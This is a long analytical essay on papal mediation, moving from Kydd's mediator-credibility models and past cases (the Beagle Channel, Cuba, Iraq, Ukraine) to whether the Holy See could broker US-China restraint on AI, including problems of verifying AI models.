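An intermediary often has to tell one side what the other will do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that someone who wants only peace has trouble being believed. One of his examples is the Falklands War of 1982. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn the Argentine president, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

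In Kydd's model, one state (the holder) has most of a disputed territory and is content with its share. The holder does not know how much a war would harm its rival (the challenger), so it does not know whether the challenger would prefer war to the present division. The holder makes an offer, and the challenger accepts it or fights.

In Kydd's example, the holder has 60 percent of the territory and would win a war 40 percent of the time. Fighting would do it damage worth 30 percent of the territory, so a war is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to it on average. The damage to the challenger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 percent. If the holder tries to keep a share *x*, the challenger fights whenever that damage would be below *x* − 0.4, so the risk of war is (*x* − 0.4)/0.4. The holder does best by keeping 45 percent and offering 55, which leaves a 12.5 percent risk of war.

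Now suppose that a mediator has private information, correct 60 percent of the time, about whether the challenger is strong enough to fight over the present division. If the holder believes the mediator, Kydd's formulas give these results:

| What the mediator tells the holder | Holder's offer | Risk of war if the mediator's information points to a weak challenger | Risk if it points to a strong one |
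|---|---|---|---|
| "The challenger is weak" | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Nothing | 55% | 10% | 15% |
| "The challenger is strong" | 58% | 3% | 5% |

War is least likely if the mediator tells the holder that the challenger is strong, whatever the mediator has learned. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always give this warning, and a holder who understands this will ignore it. A mediator has reason to be honest only if they also want the holder to keep a large share. If war would hurt the mediator as much as the holder, honesty requires the mediator to value the holder's share at least 78 percent as much as the holder does.

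Kydd concludes that mediation makes conflict less likely, but in this example even an honest mediator whom the holder believes does not reduce the average risk. The risk is 20 percent when the mediator reports weakness and 5 percent when it reports strength. Each happens half the time, so the average is 12.5 percent, the same as with no mediator. The holder still benefits, because it makes its larger offers when they are more likely to be needed.

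This model concerns warnings, whereas a pope is more likely to assure each side that the other can be trusted. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found a similar problem with such assurances. In a single encounter, a mediator who wants only cooperation will vouch for anybody, so its assurances are not very credible. A mediator who favours one side also fails. The mediators who can build trust care about the issue, want an outcome somewhere between the two sides' positions, and do not find conflict so damaging that they would say anything to avoid it.

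Kydd also considers mediators who want to keep a reputation for honesty, and the Holy See fits this type best. It expects to deal with the same governments for generations, so a lie that helps it today could do it great harm later. Moscow had some evidence of the Vatican's reliability in 1963, when the Vatican largely kept its promise not to publicise Slipyj's release.

The main reply to Kydd is that mediators do much more than report on intentions. They also draft proposals, control the agenda and provide somewhere to meet, as Kydd acknowledges. Haig himself thought that an honest broker had to be neutral above all. Kydd cites a finding that neutral interventions are associated with longer conflicts, but that may be because neutral parties take on harder cases. USIP's evidence review *Building Trust in Peace Mediation* reports that mediators widely agree on the importance of trust but not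 on what kind or how much they need.

Buzard and Horne (2024), in *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation*, model rivals who could show goodwill by making concessions but hold back because the other side might use the concessions against them later. A mediator who keeps offers confidential could ease that fear without vouching for anyone. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, examines international crises from 1918 to 2001 and warns that mediators can create artificial incentives to settle. Once their influence fades, the agreement may not last as long as one the parties had reached alone.

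### Four disputes

The table separates the Ukraine war as a whole from the humanitarian questions within it, because Russia has treated them differently.

| Dispute | Who asked for help | What the Holy See supplied | Did it propose terms? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle Channel, 1978–84 | Both governments, after the pope had sent an envoy | An envoy, a forum in Rome and draft settlements | Yes | Peace treaty |
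| United States and Cuba, 2014 | No formal joint request, but both accepted the pope's help | Letters and a meeting place | None known | Prisoner releases and restored relations |
| Iraq, 2003 | Neither Washington nor Baghdad jointly | Two envoys | Only general appeals | Invasion |
| Ukraine, the war as a whole | No joint request | Envoys and an offer to host talks | No | No peace talks under the pope |
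| Ukraine, humanitarian questions | Among others, Ukraine's churches | Envoys and telephone calls | Yes, a local truce in 2026 | Some returns of children and prisoners, and an evacuation |

### The Beagle Channel

Argentina and Chile disputed three small islands near the southern tip of South America and the rights to the surrounding sea. Arbitration under the British Crown gave the islands to Chile in 1977, but Argentina rejected the award. By December 1978 both countries' armed forces were on full alert. On 12 December the two foreign ministers agreed within minutes that the pope should mediate. Argentina's president approved the choice, but the junta overruled him later that day.

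Laudy interviewed negotiators from both countries for *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*, the most detailed account. Argentina appears to have completed its invasion plans the following week, and by one report only bad weather delayed the attack on 22 December. John Paul II, who had been pope for two months, apparently meant to wait until after Christmas to act. But the American ambassador to Chile warned the Vatican that the attack was imminent, and on 23 December the pope told both governments he was sending an envoy.

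Cardinal Antonio Samoré made four trips across the Andes. At first he gathered information and carried proposals, which is good offices in the narrow sense, but he later drafted proposals himself. On 8 January 1979 the foreign ministers met in Montevideo to sign a request for papal mediation. They discovered only on arrival that Samoré had added a promise to renounce force and withdraw troops. The Argentines accepted the addition after long deliberation.

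In Rome, Samoré usually met the delegations separately. He insisted on secrecy and removed hostile language from each side's proposals before passing them on. He also promised that no concession would bind anyone until both had signed a treaty, which dealt with the fear that Buzard and Horne describe. He began with fishing and navigation and left the islands until later.

These methods kept the two countries talking but did not get them to agree on the islands. In December 1980 the pope proposed that Chile keep all of them and that the two countries share the resources of a large "Sea of Peace". Chile accepted within a month. Argentina never formally replied, but sent a note expressing grave misgivings. Samoré then spent much of the next two years dealing with arrests on both sides, a closed border and other new disputes that threatened to end the talks.

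Laudy argues that no settlement was possible then, because Argentina insisted on having some islands and Chile would not give up any. The deadlock ended after Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands and an elected government replaced the junta in December 1983. A Chilean negotiator and an Argentine ambassador, not the pope, outlined the final deal in an unofficial paper they wrote in The Hague in July 1983. Argentina would give up its claim to the islands, and Chile would accept a narrower strip of sea. The Vatican built on this paper in its final proposal, and the two countries signed a treaty on 29 November 1984.

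The Holy See's largest contribution was therefore to keep the peace for six years while Argentine politics changed. Laudy thinks the pope was better suited to this than an elected leader, who might have pressed for a quick result. Both countries were also overwhelmingly Catholic, so neither government could easily walk out on him. The evidence of papal influence is much stronger here than for 1962, because Argentina had apparently prepared to attack, and it held off once Samoré was on his way.

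### Cuba in 2014 and Iraq in 2003

The opening between the United States and Cuba required far less of the pope. Aides to Barack Obama and Raúl Castro had been meeting secretly since June 2013, mostly in Canada. In the summer of 2014 Pope Francis wrote to both presidents, urging them to resolve the cases of certain prisoners and begin a new phase in their relations. Cardinal Jaime Ortega of Havana carried the letters. The two delegations met at the Vatican in October, and on 17 December both presidents announced the agreement and thanked the pope. Cuba freed the American contractor Alan Gross, the two countries exchanged imprisoned intelligence agents, and they restored diplomatic relations in July 2015.

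The Holy See accurately called its part "good offices", since Francis did not start the talks and the two governments might well have finished them without him. His letters probably made the agreement easier to defend at home, because each president could say that he had answered a respected outsider, not given in to an old enemy. Rychlak believes John XXIII did something similar for Khrushchev, though in this case both presidents publicly credited the pope on the day the agreement was announced. The opening was less durable than the Beagle treaty. President Donald Trump began reversing parts of it in 2017, although the change of president explains that better than Beardsley's theory does.

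In 2003 John Paul II tried to prevent the American invasion of Iraq. He sent Cardinal Roger Etchegaray to Baghdad in February to urge Saddam Hussein to cooperate with the United Nations. In March he sent Cardinal Pio Laghi to Washington with a letter for President George W. Bush. Laghi had been papal ambassador to the United States and knew the Bush family. In 1978, as papal ambassador in Buenos Aires, he had told the pope of Argentina's invasion plans. Bush received Laghi on 5 March, and the invasion of Iraq began two weeks later.

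Iraq had welcomed the pope's interest, and its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, visited him in February. But Washington had not asked for help, and its troops were already massed in Kuwait. The envoys brought no proposal that could satisfy both Bush and Saddam. Under Kydd's later model, Bush also had little reason to rely on a papal envoy's word that Saddam would cooperate, because the pope had publicly opposed the war.

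### Ukraine from 2022 to 2026

Pope Francis went to the Russian embassy to the Holy See the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He asked to meet Vladimir Putin in Moscow, but said in May that he had received no answer. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said after meeting Francis in May 2023 that Ukraine did not need mediators. Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, whom Francis sent to Kyiv and Moscow that summer, made more progress on the narrower issues of returning Ukrainian children from Russia and exchanging prisoners.

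Soon after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV offered the Vatican as a venue for talks between Russia and Ukraine. Zelensky was now receptive, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said it would be inelegant for two Orthodox countries to discuss their conflict on Catholic ground. Russia had other reasons to prefer a different venue, and the two sides held talks in Istanbul instead. Still, Leo could not have met Lavrov's objection by acting differently.

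Dulle (2026), in *On Ukraine war*, describes Leo's approach as more calculated and institutional than Francis's. Leo has left the main negotiations to others. In September 2026 he was praying for American-led efforts to succeed (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *Pope Leo expresses hope Ukraine, Russia negotiations bear fruit*). Later that month he urged European leaders to make concessions for peace but, according to Meduza's *Pope Leo XIV urges European leaders to be willing to make concessions* (2026), did not say which ones. Zuppi was in Moscow at the time, and the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru described his purpose as humanitarian.

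The Holy See's most visible result came in October 2026 at Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town near the front, where perhaps 2,000 people were trapped with little food or medicine. Christian's *From hospital, pope phones Putin to press for Ukraine ceasefire, aid* (2026) reports that Ukraine's council of churches had appealed to religious leaders around the world on 19 September. On 16 October Leo, recovering from lung surgery, telephoned Putin and asked for a ceasefire so that aid could enter and civilians could leave. The Kremlin blamed Kyiv for the crisis but said the two men had agreed to cooperate, according to Meduza's *Pope Leo XIV urges Putin to agree to a ceasefire* (2026). Three days later Leo telephoned Zelensky with a similar request, according to Crux's *Pope Leo XIV urges humanitarian cooperation between Ukraine and Russia* (2026).

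On 23 October the White House announced a local truce and credited First Lady Melania Trump. Mollman (2026), in *Melania Trump flexes diplomatic muscles with Russia-Ukraine ceasefire*, quotes her office calling her the "exclusive intermediary". The truce was in effect by 27 October, and Harvey and Reck (2026), in *Russia-Ukraine ceasefire in one city in effect*, linked it to both her appeal and the pope's. A convoy of 25 buses and nine ambulances arrived on 30 October, and evacuees reached Ukrainian-held territory the next day by way of Russia and Belarus. The war continued elsewhere, and Kopaleishvili (2026), in *Oleshky Evacuees Reach Ukrainian-Controlled Territory Amid Local Ceasefire as Russian Strikes Continue*, reports that a Russian strike on the railway station in Dnipro killed at least 15 people on 29 October.

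The evacuation was also incomplete. On 2 November Ukraine's human rights ombudsman said that some people in Oleshky still wanted to leave (Taradiuk, 2026, *Some Oleshky residents remain seeking evacuation, others still on the road*). The ombudsman added that the agreement with Russia prevented Ukraine from saying how many had got out.

The White House's claim to be the only intermediary is hard to accept, since Putin had agreed to cooperate with the pope on the same problem a week earlier. But nothing published shows that the pope's call produced the truce, and Washington had much more to offer both governments than he did. Several outsiders were asking for similar things at once, as in 1962, when U Thant was also appealing to both sides. Probably Leo helped put Oleshky on the agenda and American officials arranged the details.

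On 1 November Leo asked both sides to treat the operation as the beginning of a dialogue. Putin cooperated over Oleshky, but h.ua's *Папа Лео XIV закликав Путіна до припинення вогню* (2026), an item on a Ukrainian news-summary site, describes him as still opposed to Vatican involvement in wider negotiations.

### What the successes have in common

Four conditions recur in the cases that went well, though they are not equally important.

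- Both sides consented. Argentina and Chile asked for mediation, and Washington and Havana accepted Francis's help. In 2003 the American government did not want a mediator, and over Ukraine each side has at some point declined one. The Lateran Treaty's requirement of a mutual appeal therefore makes practical as well as legal sense.
- The parties could talk in secret. This was essential for Cuba and, for the most part, in the Beagle talks. It mattered less at Oleshky, where the pope's calls were public and an American broadcaster sent cameras, perhaps because neither government had to explain a political concession.
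- The issue was limited. Samoré kept Antarctica out of the talks altogether, and Francis wrote about prisoners as a first step. Russia has cooperated with the Holy See on children, prisoners and one town, but not on the war itself.
- A deal was already within reach. This was clearest for Cuba, where the two governments had been talking for a year. In the Beagle dispute the parties could agree in 1979 to stop preparing for war, but they could not agree on the islands until 1984.

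Slipyj's release met all four conditions. The 1962 appeal met some of them. Both governments were willing to hear from the pope and a settlement was close, but he spoke in public and about world peace in general.

The fourth condition also calls for caution about the rest. If the parties are close to agreement, a mediator will tend to look successful whether or not it contributed much. Only the Beagle case gives good evidence that the Holy See changed the outcome, because war seemed likely without it. It is also impossible to say how much each condition matters on its own, because there are so few cases and because governments that are ready to settle are more likely to consent to a mediator and to keep its secrets.

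Successes are also easier to remember. *40 years after the Beagle conflict* (2024), from the Vatican's missionary news agency, Agenzia Fides, marked the anniversary by recalling how the Holy See "managed to avoid war". In a survey of Vatican diplomacy, MercoPress (2025) wrote that John Paul II's mediation "bore fruit" two years after he spoke about the dispute in April 1982. But the negotiators Laudy interviewed gave much of the credit to the fall of the junta. Crux (2017) used the Beagle success to encourage patience over Venezuela, where Vatican-backed talks had stalled the previous December. Laghi's visit to Bush produced nothing to commemorate, and a secret approach that one government turned down may never become public.

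It is also hard to tell beforehand whether a deal is within reach. Samoré's team had questioned both delegations for a year and a half before the pope made his proposal in December 1980, and one of the Chilean negotiators was convinced that the Vatican expected Argentina to accept it.

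## The case for the Holy See as a go-between on AI

Within days of his election in May 2025, Leo XIV called artificial intelligence one of the biggest challenges facing humanity. A year later he devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to it. He has asked governments to slow the technology down, regulate it, keep people in control of decisions to use force, and build international institutions to oversee AI.

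The Holy See can pursue these aims in three ways. It can teach, by saying publicly what governments and companies ought to do. It can host meetings between people who disagree. It can also act as a go-between, carrying private messages between governments as Morlion and Cousins did in 1962. A pope may be very active in the first two roles without taking on the third.

### From the encyclical to the Geneva talks

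Leo linked AI to the arms race before the encyclical. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he complained that private economic and financial interests were pushing countries towards new military technology, some of it powered by AI. An Associated Press report in Newsday says he thought this fed the "irrationality" of military deterrence. John XXIII had criticized deterrence more gently in *Pacem in terris*. In May, according to the Connecticut broadcaster CPTV, Leo warned that investment in AI and high-tech weapons was leading the world into a "spiral of annihilation".

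When Leo XIV (2026) presented the encyclical on 25 May, he said AI had to be "disarmed", meaning freed from ways of thinking that turn it into "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared it to nuclear energy, which should serve everyone, and added that disarming was not enough because "we must build".

The same demand appears in paragraph 110 of the encyclical. Leo describes AI in paragraph 100 as a valuable aid that needs careful attention, and he does not ask governments to abolish it, whereas John XXIII called for a ban on nuclear weapons. A government can dismantle a warhead and keep its nuclear power stations, but the same AI model may help both a doctor and a military planner. "Disarming" AI therefore has to mean restricting what people do with it. Leo is most specific about these restrictions when he discusses weapons, and he refers to paragraphs 198 to 200 for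 the principle that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control.

ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the encyclical also called for robust regulation and a slowdown. The slowdown became a much larger public issue in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Several companies, including Anthropic, called for slower development, while President Trump dismissed fears of AI going rogue as a "hoax". *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026), in the Jesuit magazine America, points out that Leo had been talking about a pause long before September.

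On 28 September, on the flight home from France, a reporter asked Leo what the United States and China should do to make their AI safe. He said that experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that it would be irresponsible to ignore them, although he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. He wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations to meet and look at what was happening. The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France* (2026), a report in Brooklyn's Catholic newspaper, notes that he did not mention either country directly. In both reports, he calls for talks but makes no new demand for a pause.

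A month later, on 30 October, Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican that people who see AI merely as a race to be won may look only at the finishing line and forget those left behind. He also encouraged the states that would meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

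The meeting in Geneva was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the United Nations secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had already described the conference as the clearest path to negotiating a binding agreement. The Holy See then submitted a paper asking for a moratorium and a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with a ban on those that choose people as targets, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

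In October, Leo left his "most urgent" point for last, a point that Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) also emphasised. He thought that people already knew many of the ethical principles that should guide AI but lacked institutions able to put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways to hold decision-makers to account, particularly at the international level. This is less sweeping than the worldwide public authority John XXIII proposed, but it also depends on the consent of the governments it would oversee.

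On 2 December Leo XIV received participants in the twentieth world summit of Nobel peace laureates. In *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace* (Leo XIV, 2026), he asked them to extend their work for peace to the development and responsible use of AI, so that it would serve human dignity and not become a tool of division, domination or violence. He repeated his wish for a "disarmed and disarming" peace, a phrase close in spirit to John XXIII's hope that disarmament would reach "men's very souls". But he did not mention the rivalry between the United States and China or offer to mediate.

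### Teacher, host and messenger

Most of Leo's work on AI has been teaching. In Geneva the Holy See went further by proposing terms, but it was speaking for itself at a conference of states, whereas in the Beagle dispute it had drafted terms at the request of both sides. A government that opposes a ban on autonomous weapons would regard the Holy See in Geneva as an advocate for the other side.

Papal diplomats help to deliver this teaching. USCCB's *Pope urges people to protect, cultivate even smallest signs of peace, hope* (2025), from the American bishops' conference, reports that Leo planned to give signed copies of his World Day of Peace message to visiting heads of state throughout 2026, and that Vatican ambassadors would distribute it to leaders in the countries where they serve. The Holy See can therefore get a document to many governments, but this one was the pope's own. A go-between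 would have to carry one government's messages to another and bring back the answers.

The Holy See has also hosted an assembly on AI and nuclear war, which met from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence outside Rome. Isabella H. de Carvalho reported in Vatican News that more than 200 people attended and that the encyclical had inspired the event. The participants included Nobel laureates, former heads of state and university representatives. Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026) counts 30 laureates and also mentions representatives of large technology companies. The assembly ended with the Rome Declaration, a statement of principles that laureates signed at Rome's city hall.

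The assembly resembled the Dartmouth conferences in some respects. Former leaders and company representatives can discuss ideas that serving officials would find awkward and take those ideas home, but they cannot commit a government. The Dartmouth conference at Andover became useful during the missile crisis because Morlion had a question to put to both capitals and people in the room could telephone the White House and Moscow. Issuing a declaration to the whole world does not require such access, and no one is asked to reply.

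The Holy See can also host part of a private negotiation, as it did for the United States and Cuba in 2014. A meeting on AI might lead to something similar, particularly if American and Chinese participants came with their governments' knowledge. The assembly shows that the Holy See can bring prominent people together to discuss AI, which is a useful start but is not evidence of a channel between the two governments.

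There is less evidence for the role of messenger. On the plane Leo said the Vatican had its own commission on AI and had received "many contacts" from people in different fields since the encyclical appeared. He did not say whether they included American or Chinese officials. Even an official who had called to discuss the encyclical would not necessarily have asked the Vatican to pass on a message.

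Washington's public reaction has been mixed. Trump rejects the warnings that Leo takes seriously. But OSV News' *AI and warfare* reports that Vice President JD Vance told graduates of the US Air Force Academy that he wanted to "endorse" the pope's concerns about AI and warfare. This suggests that the pope has a sympathetic listener in the administration, although Vance was offering a public compliment and not requesting help.

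A private approach could exist without appearing in speeches or news reports. Cousins's missions and the American talks with Cuba both stayed secret for long periods. The public record shows that the Holy See has acted as a teacher and a host on AI, but not whether anyone has asked it to carry a message or whether it has offered to.

The pope's supporters have also tended to praise his teaching. Mares (2026), in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, reports that the laureates who gathered in July thought the encyclical could help prevent nuclear war driven by AI. Christian (2026), in *Experts*, cites two Catholic specialists who considered the calls for a slowdown worth heeding and thought the Church was helping to shape the discussion. Neither judgement is a proposal for the pope to send an envoy between Washington and Beijing, so the argument for sending one has to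 draw mainly on what papal envoys and their helpers achieved in earlier disputes.

### What a papal messenger could add

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, can already speak to each other directly. They met in Washington in the week before Leo's flight from France and agreed to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security. A papal messenger would therefore have to do something the two governments find hard to do themselves.

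The most promising task for the Holy See is to ask a question that neither government wants to be seen asking. Trump often says that the United States must stay ahead of China, and he has described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy by his opponents. If he privately wanted to know whether China would accept some limit, an official inquiry could leak and make him look inconsistent. Xi has said that AI should always remain under human control, but he might hesitate to propose a limit first in case Washington took it as a sign that China was falling behind.

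A papal envoy could ask both leaders, as the pope's own question, whether they would hold back a certain kind of AI system if the other side did the same and they could check. Either leader could say no without having made or refused an official offer. Morlion's question from Andover worked this way, since Kennedy could refuse the terms privately and the pope could then drop them. Even a refusal can help if it shows which proposals are not worth pursuing.

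Discretion also matters because a government that says it would accept a slowdown reveals something about its fears, and perhaps about how far its own programme has advanced. Its rival could use that information without slowing down, which is the risk Buzard and Horne describe. A messenger could reduce that risk by keeping each side's conditional offer secret until the two offers matched.

The Vatican was discreet about Slipyj's release, which is some evidence that it would keep such offers secret. The case was small, but it would matter to officials deciding whether to trust the Holy See with a sensitive question.

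The Holy See has no stake in who wins the AI race, because it has no national AI industry to promote and no armed forces that would benefit from a breakthrough. Many governments that could offer to mediate hope to build such an industry themselves, or depend on one of the two rivals for their security. An American official might reasonably worry that another government's envoy would use what they learned to benefit their own country, but would have much less reason to worry about a papal envoy.

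But the Holy See does have preferences about AI. Leo wants slower development and more regulation, so Kydd's doubts about peacemakers apply to him, and governments might discount his assurance that the other side was ready to hold back. The Holy See's lack of a national stake is a good reason to trust it with a message, but a weaker reason to believe its opinion of the sender. It would therefore be more credible if it passed on each side's exact words and let the recipients judge them.

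The Holy See's diplomatic network would help with continuity. A permanent service can keep a subject under discussion when political leaders lose interest or leave office, as it did in the Beagle talks. An understanding about AI might need even more patient attention, because new systems would keep creating issues that the original negotiators had not foreseen. The Holy See has no relations with Beijing, but in 1962 it had none with either superpower and still found people to carry messages.

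Leo can also reach the people who would have to decide. Putin and Zelensky both took his calls about Oleshky. His December audience included José Ramos-Horta, a Nobel laureate and the serving president of Timor-Leste. Leo also has unusual access to the AI industry for a religious leader. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped him launch the encyclical in May, which ABC News described as part of an effort to engage Silicon Valley.

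Contact with AI companies is useful because they build the systems and make many of the decisions about training and release. If only governments used the channel, they could miss practical objections from the firms that would have to carry out an agreement. A papal envoy could hear those objections in confidence and raise them with officials. But the Chinese government would find this fair only if the envoy knew Chinese developers as well as Leo's advisers know American ones, and the launch with Olah does not help build those relationships.

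The pope could also praise restraint publicly. A leader who delays a powerful system needs a way to describe the decision other than as falling behind. In October, Leo said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. A president or chief executive could use that argument to present a delay as responsible, and the delay would be easier to defend if the pope repeated the argument at the right moment.

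Here the opening between the United States and Cuba is a better model than the appeal of 1962, because the pope's part became public only once there was an agreement to announce. With AI, early public praise could backfire by drawing attention to one side's concession before the other had matched it. The pope would do better to wait until both governments were ready to explain what they had agreed.

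The notification mechanism would be a sensible first subject. Both leaders have agreed to explore it, and it is much narrower than a general slowdown. Officials would still have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and how much to reveal about the system involved. A papal envoy could try out possible answers with each side before either proposed them officially. The mechanism would be a small test of good faith, as Slipyj's release was.

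If American and Chinese officials can settle those details directly, they will not need the pope. His help would be more useful if their talks stalled over a misunderstanding, as the test ban talks had when Kennedy sent Cousins back to Khrushchev in April 1963.

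## The case against: how the AI race differs from October 1962

John XXIII's chance to mediate in 1962 depended on circumstances that the AI race mostly lacks. A papal messenger might still help if American and Chinese officials misunderstood each other over AI and could not resolve the misunderstanding themselves.

| Condition | October 1962 | The AI race in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dispute | Missiles at known sites in Cuba | Which country builds the most capable AI first |
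| Time pressure | A few days before a likely American attack | No date by which either government must decide |
| Who can carry out a deal | Two governments that owned the weapons | Governments and private companies |
| Checking that the other side complies | Aerial photographs and counts at sea | No agreed method |
| Contact between the leaders | Slow letters and envoys | Frequent meetings and a planned line for AI incidents |

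Trump and Xi have direct access to each other, which removes much of the need for a go-between. Kennedy and Khrushchev held only one summit, in Vienna in June 1961, and during the crisis their letters took hours to arrive. Their governments did not agree to set up a direct teletype link until June 1963. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), officials expect a fourth meeting in Miami in December.

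### The Holy See and Beijing

The Holy See has had no diplomatic relations with Beijing since 1951, when the new communist government expelled the pope's representative. It is the only government in Europe that recognises Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Beijing has long demanded that the Holy See break with Taipei before the two establish relations.

The Holy See's recognition of Taiwan is a bigger obstacle than the one John XXIII faced. The Holy See had no embassy in Moscow in 1962, but it did not recognise a rival government of Russia. If Xi publicly accepted the pope's help on AI, he would give a prominent diplomatic role to one of Taiwan's few remaining allies.

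The Vatican and China do talk, mainly about bishops. Under a provisional agreement of September 2018, Chinese authorities take part in choosing Catholic bishops and the pope gives the final approval. The parties have never published the agreement but have renewed it three times, most recently in 2024 for four years. On 5 November 2026 Leo's secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, said that it still applied and that Leo had assented to the appointments made under it. Limbu (2026), in *Cardinal Parolin confirms Pope Leo's approval of China bishop appointments*, also quotes Parolin as conceding that "all agreements are imperfect", including the Chinese one. The Catholic Herald's *Vatican-China relations on display at key meeting* (2026) presents the remarks as a commitment to continue.

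The results have been mixed. In July Rome and Beijing agreed on a bishop for Chifeng in Inner Mongolia, a post that had been vacant for 20 years. *Vatican, Beijing agree on new China bishop as ordination fills 20-year vacancy* (Shi, 2026) describes their contact as uneasy but continuing. By September Leo had approved another bishop whom the state-run church had selected. The Catholic Herald's *China deal under scrutiny as Leo approves bishop for vacant diocese* reports questions about whether this man had taken part in persecuting Catholics. Angelus News' *Centennial of Chinese bishops highlights tension over sinicization, Rome ties* (2026) reports that, according to the charity Aid to the Church in Need, persecution of Chinese Christians is growing. "Sinicization" is the government's campaign to make religions conform to Chinese culture and party policy.

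The Holy See therefore wants something from Beijing that has nothing to do with AI. American officials might wonder whether a papal envoy would soften a message to protect the Church in China. In September 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, publicly warned that the Vatican would endanger its moral authority if it renewed its agreement with Beijing. The Vatican also wanted something from Moscow in 1962, but Slipyj's release largely settled that request. China will need new bishops for as long as it has Catholics, so Beijing can always threaten to cooperate less.

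### Leo XIV and the Trump administration

Leo was born in Chicago and is the first pope from the United States, but his relationship with its government has not been easy. In 2025 he criticised its treatment of immigrants. The disagreement over AI became public in September 2026, when reporters took what he said on the flight from France as a reply to Trump. An Associated Press report in the Chicago Sun-Times quotes his warning that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen."

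The disagreement is unlikely to fade. Lotz (2026), in *Pope Leo rejects AI "fake news" claims*, describes AI as a key part of Leo's papacy. A week after the flight, Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*, reported that Trump was still pushing for rapid development of AI and data centres.

Vice President Vance's praise for the pope's concerns about AI in warfare suggests that some in the administration would listen to the pope. But the administration claimed sole credit for the local truce at Oleshky, so it may not want to give him a role in negotiations with China and share the credit for an agreement.

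There is no public record of either government refusing papal help on AI, or of anyone offering it. On present evidence, both governments might consent, but each would probably have to keep its consent secret. At least until a deal was done, that secrecy would rule out the public praise that Rychlak thinks helped Khrushchev.

### Counting missiles and checking models

In 1962 the Americans knew what they wanted Khrushchev to remove, and they could see whether he had. Castro kept inspectors out of Cuba, but in November Soviet crews uncovered the missiles aboard their ships so that American sailors and pilots could count them.

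An AI model is much harder to count than a missile. Its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, form a file that someone can copy and hide on ordinary storage drives. Inspectors who found the file would still have to test the model to learn what it could do. The large data centres where companies train leading models are easier to find, because satellites can photograph the buildings and their electricity use is hard to conceal. But inspectors could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

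Technical methods of verification may come. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of what it had trained. This would require both governments to let inspectors examine some of their most valuable hardware, and neither has agreed to that.

Counting the chips inside a country would also miss the computing power that its organisations rent abroad. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new limits cover data centres in other countries, where Chinese organisations can rent time on chips they are not allowed to buy.

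Companies further complicate any agreement. Kennedy and Khrushchev commanded the forces in the crisis, though not completely, since Soviet officers shot down the U-2 without Moscow's approval. In the AI race, private companies train most of the leading models and decide when to release them. Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) argues that the US government has "largely abdicated" its role in setting safeguards. This overstates how much power it has given up, because Washington can still restrict chip exports. But if Trump promised Xi that American companies would train their models more slowly, he would need their cooperation or new laws to keep his word. Xi has more control over Chinese companies, but several of them publish their models' weights, which no government can recall once people around the world have downloaded them.

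The AI race also has no deadline like the one in October 1962, when Khrushchev had only days to settle before a likely attack. Each government may expect a few more months of progress to strengthen its position.

The two governments also fear something different. American officials often warn about coming second. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Anyone who believes this will see slowing down as the dangerous choice.

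### Why saving face would not be enough

A face-saving formula makes it politically easier to give something up, but it does not help either government check whether the other has kept its promise. A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10 points. It would lose 30 points if its rival secretly kept going, and 2 points either way from criticism at home for accepting a limit. If it sees a 40 percent chance of cheating, the agreement is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 − 2 = −8 points. A pope whose praise silenced all the critics would raise this to −6, and the government would still refuse. Inspections that cut the chance of cheating to 10 percent would raise it to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 2 = 4, and the government would accept even without the pope's praise.

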